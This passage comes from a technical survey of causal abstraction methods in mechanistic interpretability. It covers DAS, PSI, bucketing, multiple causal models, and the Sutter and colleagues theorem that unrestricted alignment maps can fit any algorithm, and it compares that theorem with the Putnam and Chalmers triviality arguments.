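DAS was the strongest of the original methods on most tasks. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that one team beat it in a competition based on MIB by adding non-linear steps to the search. The benchmark's version of RAVEL covers a city's continent, country and language. Averaged over the layers of Llama 3.1 8B, DAS scored 75, 58 and 63 on these, and the simpler of the team's two methods scored 84, 70 and 72. These gains are large, but Arad and colleagues warn that the map itself might have learned the variable instead of finding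 it in the network. A sufficiently flexible map can fit almost any causal model, so the gains need controls of the kind used for Alpaca to show that they reflect better explanations.

*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, November 2026) introduced PSI, a method that matched DAS on several MIB tasks without giving the search a causal model. PSI still learns a small set of directions, but the researcher supplies only a list of possible answers and a rule for what a swap should do to them.

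In one example, the base question asks about the colour of coconuts and has four options labelled X, C, P and A, of which the second is correct. The source is a different question whose fourth option is correct. If the swapped directions hold the position of the correct option, the network should answer A instead of C. To get this expected answer for DAS, a researcher writes a procedure that finds the right option, records its position and returns the letter there. PSI needs only the four letters and the rule that the source's position replaces the base's. It gets the source's position from the network's own probabilities for that question.

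The next table gives IIA in Llama 3.1 8B as a percentage, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. The first four rows are multiple-choice tasks. The carry is the 1 that moves to the tens column when the last digits add up to ten or more.

| Variable | Random directions | All activations | DAS | PSI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position, simple questions | 33 (33) | 46 (68) | 77 (91) | 80 (91) |
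| Answer letter, simple questions | 16 (31) | 77 (100) | 94 (100) | 98 (100) |
| Position, science questions | 33 (33) | 47 (72) | 74 (84) | 80 (92) |
| Answer letter, science questions | 17 (28) | 68 (100) | 88 (99) | 97 (100) |
| Carry in addition | 26 (26) | 35 (45) | 54 (65) | 52 (64) |

The answer letter is an easy target, since swapping all the activations at the best layer already gives 100%. The position is a better test of the search, because swapping all the activations works much less well. PSI outperforms DAS in the table partly because it had more training data and more training steps. Muratore and Mathis found that the two methods performed about the same when data and steps were held equal, and that PSI did worse on RAVEL. The rule is also not always easier to write than a causal model. For the carry, the researcher must list which sums have one and which don't, which requires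 solving the problem.

PSI does not need a causal model because IIA uses only the model's output after a swap, not the steps that led to it. A high score for the position variable therefore supports the claim that later layers use those directions as a position, but not any particular account of how the network found the right option, even if the researcher used one to produce the labels.

Taking the labels from the network also helps when it makes mistakes, because a swap transfers what the network computed, which may differ from the correct answer. Muratore and Mathis compared PSI with a search trained on the correct answers to science questions. They used Gemma 2 2B, which got about a fifth of the training questions wrong. In 111 of the held-out pairs, the network had answered the source question wrongly. After the swap in these pairs, it gave the position of that wrong answer 85.9% of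 the time with PSI and 72.1% of the time with the search trained on correct answers.

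## How the intermediate variables are chosen

DAS can find where a network stores a variable, but a researcher first has to decide which variable to look for. The swap test then compares only the causal models on the researcher's list. If none of them describes the procedure the network follows, the causal model that scores best will be wrong or incomplete.

### Where candidate graphs come from

Sometimes researchers know the procedure in advance. Gupta and colleagues trained the InterpBench networks to follow given programs, so each program supplies its own graph. Senthil Kumar took the graph for the "John and Mary" task from the algorithm that Wang and colleagues had worked out for GPT-2.

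A theory of the task can also supply a graph. The graph for hierarchical equality, which compares the items within each pair and then compares the two results, comes from psychology. Geiger and colleagues recount that psychologists have long used the task to test abstract thought in infants and animals. Some researchers argued that it requires manipulating symbols, and that neural networks would not generalise correctly. The graph represents the procedure these researchers had in mind, and DAS later found it in a neural network.

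Often the graph is the analyst's guess. Wu and colleagues wrote down four ways to check whether an amount lies within a price range, and they could have written down more. Pîslar and colleagues point out that every task has infinitely many solutions, because one can always add useless steps. Sun and Toneva call the choice of candidates highly ad hoc, and note that it is often unclear how to write down even one plausible candidate for a complex task. Nobody has a short graph for continuing an arbitrary paragraph, which is what developers train language models to do.

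One alternative is to learn the variables from data. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) proves that an existing algorithm can recover a causal abstraction without a proposed graph if the detailed system has a "low-rank" structure. Roughly, this means many of its variables play similar roles, so a few hidden factors can replace them. Such a structure is plausible for genes and neurons, but somebody would still have to work out what each factor means.

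### Detail against fit

A causal model that only passes on the finished answer can fit at every layer, as it did in the GPT-2 trained to add three numbers. It fits any network that answers correctly, if the swaps replace the whole layer. Choosing the causal model with the highest IIA would therefore favour this output-only model, even though it doesn't explain how the network computes the answer.

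Sun and Toneva measure how much a causal model leaves unspecified by how much the networks that satisfy it can differ. Every network that gives the right answers satisfies a causal model that specifies only the output, while a causal model with one variable per neuron may fit only a single set of weights. Useful explanations fall between these extremes, and some mismatch with the network is normal. In practice, it is hard to tell from an IIA of 0.8 what the causal model is missing.

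### Finding what the graph lacks

In May 2026, Li and colleagues proposed finding the missing distinction by sorting the inputs into groups, which they call buckets. It works as follows:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find an alignment for the current causal model, for example with DAS.
3. Try swaps between all pairs of inputs, and link two inputs if the swaps between them succeed in both directions.
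4. Search for a large group in which at least 98% of pairs are linked, set it aside, and repeat with the remaining inputs.
5. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to, and look at what separates the groups.

The earlier tests on BERT also looked for groups of linked inputs, but they required every pair to be linked, so one failed swap could break up an otherwise coherent group. Because finding the largest group exactly is usually impractical, Li and colleagues start from each of the ten best-connected inputs in turn and repeatedly add the input that keeps the group most densely linked.

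They tested the method on the formula (o1 and o2) or o3, using GPT-2 small trained on lists of six items. Here o1 and o2 each mean that a particular pair of items differs, and o3 means that another pair is the same. Although they knew the formula, they started from an output-only causal model. As expected, DAS found the answer almost perfectly at the end of the prompt. It also found an earlier location where IIA was about 0.78.

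A separate search located o3 at that earlier place. If a swap there replaces only o3, the output-only model should fail in a predictable way. Writing p for "o1 and o2", as before, the results are:

| p in base | p in source | o3 in source | Network's output | Output-only model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | true | true | true |
| false | false | false | false | false |
| true | true | either | true | true |
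| true | false | true | true | true |
| true | false | false | true | false |
| false | true | true | true | true |
| false | true | false | false | true |

The network and the causal model disagree only if p differs between the two inputs and o3 is false in the source. Since p is true for a quarter of the inputs, it differs in 37.5% of swaps, and o3 is false in half of those. The expected IIA is therefore about 0.81, close to the observed value.

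Bucketing separated the inputs in the same way. In one group, p was always false, so the answer depended only on o3. In the other, p was always true. Swaps within the second group are uninformative because the answer stays true regardless of the swap. The boundary between the groups reveals the missing variable.

Li and colleagues then added p to the causal model and repeated the process. DAS found p almost perfectly at one place in layer 7 and less well at an earlier place in layer 5. Swaps at the earlier place again split the inputs into two groups, and o1 was always false in one group. This suggested that the earlier place held only part of p, and that p should be broken into o1 and o2.

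GPT-2 therefore appears to compute p, the intermediate value in (o1 and o2) or o3, rather than the two intermediate values of the equivalent formula. A network could compute both, so searching directly for the other formula's variables would be a useful further check.

The method still relies on a person to recognise what separates the groups. That was easy here because the researchers already had the truth values of o1, o2 and o3. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that bucketing needs a defined task and a starting hypothesis, and that they tested it mainly on causal models with a single variable.

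### Positions in a list

The next case is a language model whose failures other researchers had already described. The prompt contains ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer", followed by a question about who filled a certain container. Earlier work suggested that language models answer by finding the position of the relevant sentence and retrieving the name from there. The causal model therefore has one intermediate variable, the position of that sentence.

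In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, Li and colleagues swapped all the layer 15 activations at the last word of the prompt. Only 24% of pairs of inputs were linked. The densely linked group consisted mostly of questions about the first three sentences or the last one, while questions about the other six sentences fell mainly outside it.

A classifier that used this rule to select new inputs raised IIA to 90%, with 81% of pairs linked. A classifier that used features of the network's activations raised it to 98%, with 97% linked. These scores apply only to the inputs the classifiers selected, so they show where one can trust the position variable, not how well it explains the whole task. The simpler rule's advantage is that a person can apply it by reading the prompt.

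Bucketing did not reveal what happens in the middle of the list. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had answered that question by choosing inputs for which different variables predict different answers. Their base input is "Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Tim loves. The source input is "Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, Tim loves tea", followed by a question about what Ann loves. After a swap, there are four possibilities:

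- If the swapped state holds a position, the answer is jam, because Ann was second in the source and jam is second in the base.
- If it holds the name in the question, the answer is ale, because Ann loves ale in the base.
- If it holds a pointer to the source's answer, the answer is pie.
- If the swap has no effect, the answer is tea.

With 20 sentences in the list, position controlled the answer at the start and end but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. In the middle, the network also used the name and the pointer, and how much it used them depended on which word the question asked for. Many of the remaining answers came from sentences near the predicted position, so the network seemed to locate the position only roughly.

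Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested for the pointer separately, because swapping the answer itself would also give "pie". They changed the source's answer to "cod", which does not appear in the base. Swapping at the same layer as before did not produce "cod", but swapping one layer later did. So the earlier state seems to point to a word in the prompt, while the later one seems to hold the word itself.

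They combined the three variables in one causal model. For the item in sentence i, it computes the score

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; i_P, σ²) + w_name × 1[i = i_N] + w_pointer × 1[i = i_R],

where i_P, i_N and i_R are the sentences indicated by the position, the name and the pointer, and N is a bell curve around i_P. The researchers fitted the weights and the width σ to the results of swaps. The position has a single weight, while σ and the weights for the name and the pointer can vary along the list.

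On combinations held back from fitting, the three-variable causal model's predicted probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to those of Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, where 1 is a perfect match. A causal model with only an exact position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 from giving every sentence the same probability. Replacing the exact position with a bell curve, without adding the other two variables, raised the score to about 0.76. Much of the simplest model's error therefore came from treating the position as exact, and adding the other two variables removed most of the rest. The same mixture of mechanisms appeared in all nine language models tested, which had 2 to 72 billion parameters.

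### When a linked group means little

In their last case, Li and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for directions that encode the language people speak in a city, using a version of DAS that also penalises changes to other attributes, such as the city's country or time zone. On held-out inputs, IIA was only 14.3%. About 10% of pairs were linked, and bucketing produced one group of English-speaking cities and one of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%.

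These high scores are weak evidence that the directions encode the language. A swap between two English-speaking cities should leave the answer as "English", so a swap that had no effect would also pass. In the list task, by contrast, the linked group contained several positions, and swaps between them had to change the answer. Li and colleagues consider the language result a failure because the search separated a few large clusters of cities instead of finding a general variable.

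The failure may also come from the search rather than the causal model. In the MIB benchmark, DAS did much better on language in the same network, though the training and test were different. Bucketing shows which swaps fail, but not whether the graph or the alignment caused the failure.

### Using several causal models at once

A network may also be at different stages of a calculation for different inputs. Pîslar and colleagues suggest this happens in the GPT-2 they trained to add three numbers. No informative causal model fitted its middle layers for all inputs. They therefore divide the inputs into groups and give each group its own causal model.

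For example, a combined model could add x and y first if x is at most 3, add y and z first if x is from 4 to 6, and add all three numbers at once if x is larger. The variables of the unused models are empty for that input. A search uses swaps to find the actual groups. For each candidate model, it adds inputs one at a time for as long as IIA within the group stays above a chosen threshold. It keeps the candidate with the largest group and repeats the process on the remaining inputs. Any inputs left at the end go to the output-only model.

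The explanation then has a required IIA and a coverage, which is the share of inputs assigned to a model more informative than the output-only model. Assigning every input to the output-only model gives perfect IIA but zero coverage.

The clearest figures come from a logic task with 64 possible inputs, such as "not ((not X) and Y)". One can evaluate the inner bracket and then apply the outer "not", or first move the outer "not" inwards to get "X or (not Y)". Pîslar and colleagues built a separate causal model for each intermediate value in these two methods and tested the models at layer 10 of a GPT-2 that solved the task perfectly.

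When the required IIA was 100%, the individual causal models in the main comparisons covered at most half of the inputs. Combining a model that uses the original value of X with one that uses the value of X after its own "not", if it has one, raised coverage to 75%. Another pair, with one variable for whether X has its own "not" and another for the value of X after both that "not" and the outer one, reached 88%. When the required IIA was only 80%, both single and combined models covered every input. In the addition task, too, combining models increased coverage mainly when the required IIA was 90% or more.

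These gains come partly from the method. The search chooses the groups using the same swaps that it then scores, and with only 64 inputs it can fit chance patterns in the data. It also scores each group separately, so swaps between inputs from different groups do not count. A combined model is more convincing if a simple rule predicts which causal model applies to a new input. The classifier in bucketing tests for such a rule, and the "first three or last" rule in the list task is a good example.

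### Many explanations for one network

Even an explanation with a perfect score may not be the only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough to list every candidate explanation. One of the networks computes "exclusive or", which is true if exactly one of two inputs is true.

A search for circuits, meaning parts of the network that reproduce its answers on their own, found 85. On average, a circuit could be read as a set of logical operations in 535.8 ways, for a total of more than 45,000 readings. A second search started with candidate algorithms and looked for them in the network, and it found 159 perfect mappings between an algorithm and parts of the network. Larger networks allowed more explanations.

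The numbers are high partly because the task is simple. Two true-or-false inputs give only 16 pairs of base and source, so there are few swaps that could rule out an explanation. The counts also combine several kinds of disagreement. For example, two mappings may assign the same algorithm to different neurons, which matters to an engineer who wants to edit a variable but not to someone who only wants to know the algorithm. Still, if a network this small has so many perfect explanations, finding one in a language model is weak evidence that no others exist.

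Preferring the simplest explanation does not always narrow the choice to one. Suppose two neurons each copy an input x, and the output is true if their sum is above 0.5. Setting either neuron to zero changes no answers, so each one is a minimal circuit on its own. They are interchangeable, so no simplicity rule could favour one over the other. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) makes this point about symmetry in general.

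Suppose that, in this example, x is true in the base and false in the source. Swapping one neuron leaves the output true, because the other still holds its base value. Only swapping both gives the source's answer, so the correct alignment includes both neurons. Swaps can therefore settle some of the ambiguity that circuits leave, but not all of it, as the 159 mappings show.

### A valid abstraction that names the wrong cause

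*Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example in which a causal model passes the formal test but seems to identify the wrong cause. The detailed system has two inputs, X1 and X2, and three equations:

- X3 = X1
- X4 = X2
- X5 = X3

The output is X5, so it depends on X1 and not on X2. But suppose X1 and X2 are always equal, so the only possible inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1).

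The proposed explanation is a chain in which Y2 copies Y1 and Y3 copies Y2. The post pairs Y1 with X2, Y2 with X3, and Y3 with X5. If we run the system on (0, 0) and set X3 to 1, the output becomes 1 while X2 stays at 0. If we run the chain with Y1 = 0 and set Y2 to 1, Y3 becomes 1 while Y1 stays at 0. The two results match. They also match for the other possible input and when we set the intermediate variable to 0.

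The chain therefore counts as a valid abstraction, even though the pairing makes X2 look like the cause of the output. Allowing the input (1, 0) reveals the mistake, because the chain starts from X2 = 0 and predicts an output of 0, but the system returns 1.

A commenter argued that this is a general problem with untested inputs, since for any causal model that fits a system on a given set of inputs, one can invent another system that behaves identically on that set but differently on one more input. The post's author agreed but said the main point was that the chain misdescribes how the system works even on the two original inputs.

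Another reply suggested that explanations can be useful even if they hold only in typical cases, but that they should state their conditions, which for the chain would be "X1 = X2". The author accepted that adding this condition would make the chain's predictions correct, but not that it would make the chain a good explanation of the mechanism.

Correct predictions are not enough here, but the problem comes as much from the example's restricted inputs as from the definition. Since X1 and X2 are always equal, Y1 has the same value on every permitted input whether it is paired with X1 or X2. Changing X2 alone would distinguish the two pairings, because the output would stay the same while the chain predicts a change. However, the example excludes inputs where X1 and X2 differ.

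Real data can cause the same problem. If every city in a test set has a different country and a different language, swaps between whole cities cannot show whether the network uses the country or the language. The test set needs cities that share a language but not a country, such as Madrid and Lima. If the condition is stated, as the reply proposed, the user at least knows which inputs to add.

### When several descriptions are true

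Having more than one correct causal model is not always a defect. Geiger and colleagues note that people ordinarily describe computations at several levels. The same training run can be described as stochastic gradient descent, more specifically as Adam, or more specifically still as Adam with a certain step size. The two successful causal models for Alpaca likewise describe the same computation at different levels of detail.

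If two causal models both pass every relevant swap, each correctly predicts the network's output, so their predictions match for any intervention that both cover. Their predictions can differ for new inputs or untested interventions, and then having more than one explanation is a practical problem, as with the two formulas for (o1 and o2) or o3.

Méloux and colleagues discuss whether explanations need to be unique. A pragmatist can accept any explanation that allows accurate prediction and control, and a pluralist can accept several at once. In physics, for example, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the same motion in different terms. Those formulations are known to be equivalent, however, whereas two causal models that pass the same swaps may differ elsewhere. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that claiming a network follows one particular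 algorithm requires evidence that singles out that algorithm.

A less accurate causal model may be more useful than an exact one. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that compares pairs correctly except in one case, where it treats two different items as equal. A causal model with that exception built in would match the network perfectly, but it would treat the exception as part of a more complicated rule rather than as a mistake. The simpler model without the exception fits slightly less well, but it lets us say that the network mistook the items for equal, which helps explain its wrong answer.

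### Comparing networks without naming the procedure

Some questions do not require a causal graph. Sun and Toneva (March 2026) ask whether two networks follow the same procedure, without first finding out what that procedure is. They treat two explanations as equivalent if every network that fits one also fits the other. The answer depends on the chosen level of detail, and they show that defining equivalence without choosing a level leads to absurd results.

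The method creates variants of each network by changing parts that do not seem to matter for the task. It then measures how well a linear transformation can convert the activations of one network into those of another. If two networks follow different procedures, a variant of the first should usually resemble another variant of the first more than a variant of the second. If they follow the same procedure, the variant of the second should be the closer match about half the time.

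Each of n rounds makes this comparison once from each network's side. If s is the total number of times that the closer match came from the same network, the score is

congruity = 1 − |s/n − 1|.

The score is 1 if the comparisons split evenly and 0 if variants always resemble their own network more. The 600 small networks with known procedures, described earlier, were used to check this measure.

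Sun and Toneva also applied the measure to the GPT-2 and Pythia families of language models on the "John and Mary" task. Other researchers had found that the models within each family share a circuit, which differs between the families. Congruity averaged 0.73 among the GPT-2 models, 0.92 among the Pythia models, and 0.13 between the two families. If the measure is reliable, one could study a Pythia model with 160 million parameters and apply the explanation to one with 2.8 billion.

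The result fits the earlier findings, but models in the same family share training data and design, which could itself make their activations similar. A few pairs from different families also scored higher than expected, and it is unclear why. A stronger test would use models from one family that are known to follow different procedures, and models from different families that follow the same one.

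## Why unrestricted alignment maps can fit any algorithm

DAS uses a rotation to search for variables, but the definition of a distributed abstraction allows any invertible alignment map, and some newer searches use non-linear ones. Sutter and colleagues proved that, under five assumptions, every causal model that solves a task is an abstraction of every network that solves it if the map can be any invertible function. When the map is unrestricted, a perfect IIA is therefore no evidence about which procedure the network follows.

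Restricting the map avoids this result but requires an assumption about how the network encodes its variables. A search limited to rotations can miss a variable encoded along a curve, while a search that allows every curve will find any variable researchers test for. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma.

### A lookup table that passes every swap

For example, a very small network can compute "and" by copying its two inputs into two hidden neurons, h1 = x1 and h2 = x2, and returning true if h1 + h2 is above 1.5. The causal model instead has an intermediate variable V, which is true if the two inputs differ, and it outputs "x1 and not V". The causal model gives the right answer for all four input combinations, although nothing in the network compares the two inputs.

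No rotation makes this causal model fit. When the base input is (1, 0) and the source input is (0, 0), V is false on the source, so the causal model returns true after the swap. But in the network, swapping one rotated coordinate raises h1 + h2 to at most about 1.21 at any angle, so the output stays false. Swapping both coordinates gives (0, 0), for which the output is also false.

An alignment map that works as a lookup table makes the algorithm fit. We number the inputs (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1) from 1 to 4, and the map gives the hidden state of input n the new coordinates u1 = n and u2 = n. We align u1 with V and leave u2 unaligned. We can read V from u1, since V is true when u1 is 2 or 3 and false when u1 is 1 or 4.

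After a swap, u1 holds the source's number and u2 holds the base's number. If the two numbers are equal, the swap changes nothing. The other 12 combinations never occur on an ordinary input, so we can choose which hidden states they convert back to. We pick unused states that lead the network to the causal model's answer.

| Base | Source | (u1, u2) after the swap | Causal model's output | Hidden state we assign |
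|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0, 0) | (1, 2) | true | (2, 2) |
| (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (4, 2) | true | (3, 3) |
| (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (1, 4) | true | (4, 4) |
| the other nine pairs | | | false | (−1, −1) to (−9, −9) |

All 16 swaps now match, so IIA is 100%. The network's weights haven't changed, and it still doesn't compare its inputs. The answers after the swaps come from the last column, which we filled in by running the causal model ourselves. To fit a different causal model for "and", we could keep the numbering and rewrite that column.

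### The theorem and its assumptions

Sutter and colleagues show that a table like this exists for networks of any size, as long as five things are true:

1. The inputs can be listed one after another, even if the list never ends.
2. Different inputs produce different activations at every layer.
3. At every layer, each possible answer has some activations that lead to it, without a tie for first place.
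4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each variable its own coordinate, in the order in which the causal model computes them, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly mild. The first holds for texts and digital images, which can be listed. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random initial weights satisfies the second with probability 1, if rounding is ignored. The third can fail in a language model whose last layer is too narrow for its vocabulary, but they cite evidence that real models can still produce practically every word.

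The proof builds the map layer by layer:

1. List all the activations that the layer can have before a swap there, including those that result from swaps in earlier layers. The first assumption makes such a list possible.
2. Give each item on the list its own number in every new coordinate. There are more real numbers than items on any list, so the numbers cannot run out. Each coordinate now identifies the layer's entire state, and the value of any variable can be looked up from it.
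3. List the new combinations of coordinates that swaps at this layer can produce.
4. For each combination, work out the causal model's output and assign an unused set of activations that leads the network to it. The third assumption supplies one suitable set. A slight change to those activations leaves the answer the same, so there are infinitely many others nearby, more than any list could use up.
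5. Match up all remaining activations one to one, so that the map is invertible everywhere.

Swaps leave the spare coordinate unchanged, so it preserves the values of earlier variables for later layers. The resulting map handles swaps of several variables at once and swaps that insert values from other swaps.

The fifth assumption is needed only for runs in which nothing changes, because the map cannot alter the output of those runs. A network that fails the task therefore still fails when the swap is between two identical inputs. But random pairs are rarely identical, so the network can still reach an IIA close to 100%.

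### Networks that cannot do the task

The theorem guarantees that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it from a limited number of swaps. Sutter and colleagues therefore tried to learn maps with a RevNet, a network of reversible layers. Each layer adds a learned function of one half of the coordinates to the other half, so subtracting the same function undoes the step. A deeper or wider RevNet gives a more flexible map. They compared RevNets with rotations and with swaps of individual neurons, and measured IIA on swaps they had not used to fit the map.

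On the hierarchical equality task, rotations fitted well in the first layer and badly in the third, as in the original DAS experiments. With a ten-layer RevNet as the alignment map, the causal models that compute one or both of the equality relations fitted almost perfectly at every layer. The earlier interpretation that the relations are gone after the first layer therefore depends on assuming that the network encodes them linearly. In a network with random weights, the most flexible RevNet raised IIA above 80%, on a task where guessing gives about 50%.

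One causal model, which stores the first object and leaves all the comparing to the last step, stayed near 50% IIA even with a RevNet. The RevNet probably lacked the capacity to fit it. When trained on 1.28 million swaps, it scored no more than 55% on those same swaps, but when Sutter and colleagues gave it only 1,000, it fitted more than 99% of them. The network being explained had kept information about which objects it was given, since no two of 1.28 million random inputs produced the same activations. But it had pushed together inputs that differ only in which objects they contain. In the third layer, the closest inputs with the same two relations were about 0.0003 apart, while the closest inputs with different relations were 0.015 apart, or 45 times as far. In the raw inputs, the second distance was only about twice the first.

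The language-model experiments used the "John and Mary" task and four Pythia models. The causal model has one intermediate variable, which records whether the giver is the first or second of the two people named. The models with 160 and 410 million parameters learn this task, but those with 31 and 70 million do not, even after full training.

With a RevNet at the middle layer, IIA was perfect in untrained models of all four sizes. It was lower in the fully trained versions of the two smallest models, the opposite of what one would expect if IIA measured what a model had learned. Sutter and colleagues suspect that late training squeezes small models' activations into a few directions, making them harder to map.

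They also followed the 410-million model through training. It starts to get the task right at around step 3,000.

| Alignment map | IIA over the course of training |
|---|---|
| RevNet, 8 layers | Nearly perfect throughout, including before training |
| RevNet, 4 layers | Similar, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| RevNet, 1 or 2 layers | Perfect only later in training |
| Rotation | Rises with the model's accuracy and approaches 100% at the end |

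The bottom row shows the most encouraging result for ordinary DAS, because the rotation fits well only once the model can do the task. But even there, the rotation's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so the rotation may have supplied part of the solution.

Failing to find a map is weak evidence too. For the untrained 31-million-parameter model, the RevNet's error barely moved between steps 4,000 and 6,000 of the search, then dropped suddenly. Anyone who had stopped at step 5,000 would have concluded that the causal model did not fit. When the team repeated the experiment on five other training runs of the 410-million-parameter model, the RevNet found no good map for one run that had learned the task, probably because the team had not tuned the search.

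### When the right answer is known

An untrained network follows no procedure for the task, so a high IIA there is clearly spurious. It is harder to tell whether a flexible map also gives misleading results for a network that does follow a procedure. Sutter and colleagues tested this with IIT, which let them choose the procedure the network would follow.

The task gives the network three pairs of objects. Let e1, e2 and e3 be true when the objects in the first, second and third pairs, respectively, are equal. The answer is (e1 and e2) or (e2 and e3), which is equivalent to e2 and (e1 or e3). As with the two formulas at the start, we cannot tell these procedures apart by behaviour alone. The team trained one network to compute "e1 and e2" and "e2 and e3" in its second layer, and another to compute e2 and "e1 or e3" there. Both were more than 99.9% accurate. The team then froze the weights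 and searched each network for both procedures. IIA at the second layer was roughly as follows.

| Formula the network follows | Rotation, correct formula | Rotation, wrong formula | RevNet, wrong formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| (e1 and e2) or (e2 and e3) | 1.00 | 0.75 | almost 1.00 |
| e2 and (e1 or e3) | 1.00 | 0.65 | 1.00 |

The rotation identified the correct formula both times, and the RevNet fitted the wrong one about as well as the right one. This is the strongest experimental evidence against unrestricted maps, because we know which formula each network follows. It is weaker evidence for rotations in general. IIT had assigned the variables to particular neurons, which is an ideal case for a linear search, and a language model may store its variables in a form that is harder for such a search to find.

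### Rocks, clocks and dials

Philosophers had a similar argument decades earlier, about what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that every ordinary physical system implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves between a fixed set of states according to a rule. Suppose the rule makes the automaton alternate between two states, A and B. A rock implements it between noon and four minutes past, by the following steps:

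1. The rock's exact physical state keeps changing, because light and gravity from its surroundings affect it, and it never repeats.
2. Call the physical states that it passes through in the four minutes s1, s2, s3 and s4.
3. Define A as "s1 or s3" and B as "s2 or s4".
4. The rock then goes through A, B, A, B, and the laws of physics take it from each state to the next.

The argument works for any object and any automaton because it doesn't depend on the particular rock or rule. John Searle made a similar point in 1992 about a wall that runs a word processor. Putnam's definition of A is a lookup table like the one above, written after the fact by someone who already knows what the automaton should do.

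David Chalmers replied in 1996 that an automaton's rule specifies the next state for every possible state, including states that never occur, whereas Putnam's labels cover only the states the rock actually passed through. If the rock had been slightly warmer at noon, it would have passed through physical states that have no label.

Chalmers saw that the counterfactual requirement was not enough. An object that contains a clock and a dial can meet it while only keeping time. We assign one dial setting to each state in which the automaton could start, then label each combination of dial setting and clock reading with the state the automaton would have reached by that time. If somebody had turned the dial differently, the object would have gone through the right sequence for the corresponding starting state.

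Chalmers also required the object to have the right structure. He described computations as combinatorial state automata, whose state is a list of components instead of a single label. To implement one, an object needs a separate part for each component, and the parts must affect one another as the automaton's rule prescribes. A clock and a dial do not have enough parts that interact in the right way.

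The theorem of Sutter and colleagues is harder to answer than Putnam's argument because its map meets much of what Chalmers required. The map works for every input and every swap, and each variable has its own coordinate. Geiger and colleagues call the theorem an even stronger triviality argument in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*.

The map does not assign variables to separate physical parts. In the "and" example, both u1 and u2 depend on both neurons. Constructive abstraction requires each variable to have its own neurons. This rule would exclude the lookup tables, but it would also exclude the variables that the DAS experiments on hierarchical equality found spread over a whole layer.

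### Implementing a procedure and explaining a network

Geiger and colleagues say that a system implements a computation if the computation is a distributed abstraction of the system under some map from a permitted class. Their definition leaves the class open, so it might contain only linear maps or every invertible map.

For example, two different circuits can compute hierarchical equality. The first computes B1, whether the first two items are equal, and B2, whether the last two are, and returns true if B1 and B2 agree. The second computes D1, which is the same as B1, but its other variable, D2, computes the final answer directly from all four items, and the output copies D2. The second circuit never compares the last two items separately.

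We can replace D2 with a new variable, "do D1 and D2 agree?". This variable always has the same value as B2, and D2 can be recovered from it and D1, so the re-description is invertible. If the class of maps includes this one, the second circuit implements the first. Intervening is awkward, though, because to make the first pair count as equal, we have to set D1 to true and also replace the equation for D2 with "are the last two items equal?".

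Many people would deny that the second circuit follows the first one's procedure. Geiger and colleagues accept that it implements the procedure and question whether saying so explains much. Their reasoning is roughly this:

1. A causal explanation identifies what makes a difference to the outcome, and says how to control it.
2. Even a contrived map does this. For every change to the causal model, it specifies a matching operation on the system, and an operation on one variable leaves the others alone.
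3. By this minimal standard, the system does implement the computation.
4. People who want an explanation usually want more. They have seen a small sample of behaviour and want to predict the rest, including what happens after further training, on a task whose limits nobody has spelled out.
5. A contrived map gives no reason to expect such predictions to succeed.

They illustrate the last two steps with a child who can do the task with shapes and faces. If the child has a general procedure for comparing pairs and can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should also be able to do the task with arrows, by applying the same procedure to them. This wouldn't work if the child relied on a lookup table, because the table would have no entry for arrows.

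This division is sensible, and it makes the disagreement with Sutter and colleagues smaller than it looks. One side calls the unrestricted notion vacuous and the other keeps it as a minimal definition, but both deny that it explains a network on its own. But the second step seems too generous. The control a lookup table offers comes from whoever filled it in. In the "and" example, we made the output true by choosing a hidden state we already knew would give "true", and we could have done that without mentioning V.

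Geiger and colleagues are also somewhat reassured by how hard the contrived maps are to find, but their observation that even multi-layered reversible networks (RevNets) could not learn them holds only for the causal model that stores the first object. RevNets learned almost perfect maps for the other two causal models of hierarchical equality and for the "John and Mary" task.

### Linear maps

The most common restriction is to allow only linear maps. This assumes that the network encodes the variable as one or more directions. The experiments above give some support for this, since rotations identified the correct formula in both IIT networks and tracked the progress of Pythia's training. Geiger and colleagues list many tasks, from arithmetic to recalling facts, on which linear methods have found variables in language models. They knew of no pretrained large language model that encodes a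 causal variable non-linearly, but researchers have searched almost entirely with linear maps and so could have missed one.

Small networks provide counterexamples. In 2024, Csordás and colleagues trained recurrent networks to repeat a sequence of symbols. Some of the networks stored each symbol as a direction and its position in the sequence as a length. Occurrences of the same symbol at different positions then lie on the same line, so no rotation can separate them.

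A low score with a rotation is also ambiguous. In the ordinarily trained networks for the three-pairs task, the IIA of the first formula rose in the last two layers early in training and then fell, while the RevNet's score stayed near 100%. The networks may have stopped using that formula, or they may have kept it and switched to a non-linear encoding, as Sutter and colleagues suggest. A linear search cannot distinguish between these possibilities. Sutter and colleagues say they lean towards the linear hypothesis because of the Pythia results, but cannot turn this intuition into a formal argument.

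### A penalty for complexity

One could instead allow any map but penalize it for complexity. This might work because the lookup table grows with the number of inputs, while a rotation does not. The table needs n(n − 1) entries for n inputs, which is 12 for the four inputs above and 999,000 for a thousand. A rotation of 16 neurons takes 120 numbers for any number of inputs. In Pythia, the RevNet depth needed for a perfect score also fell as the model learned the task.

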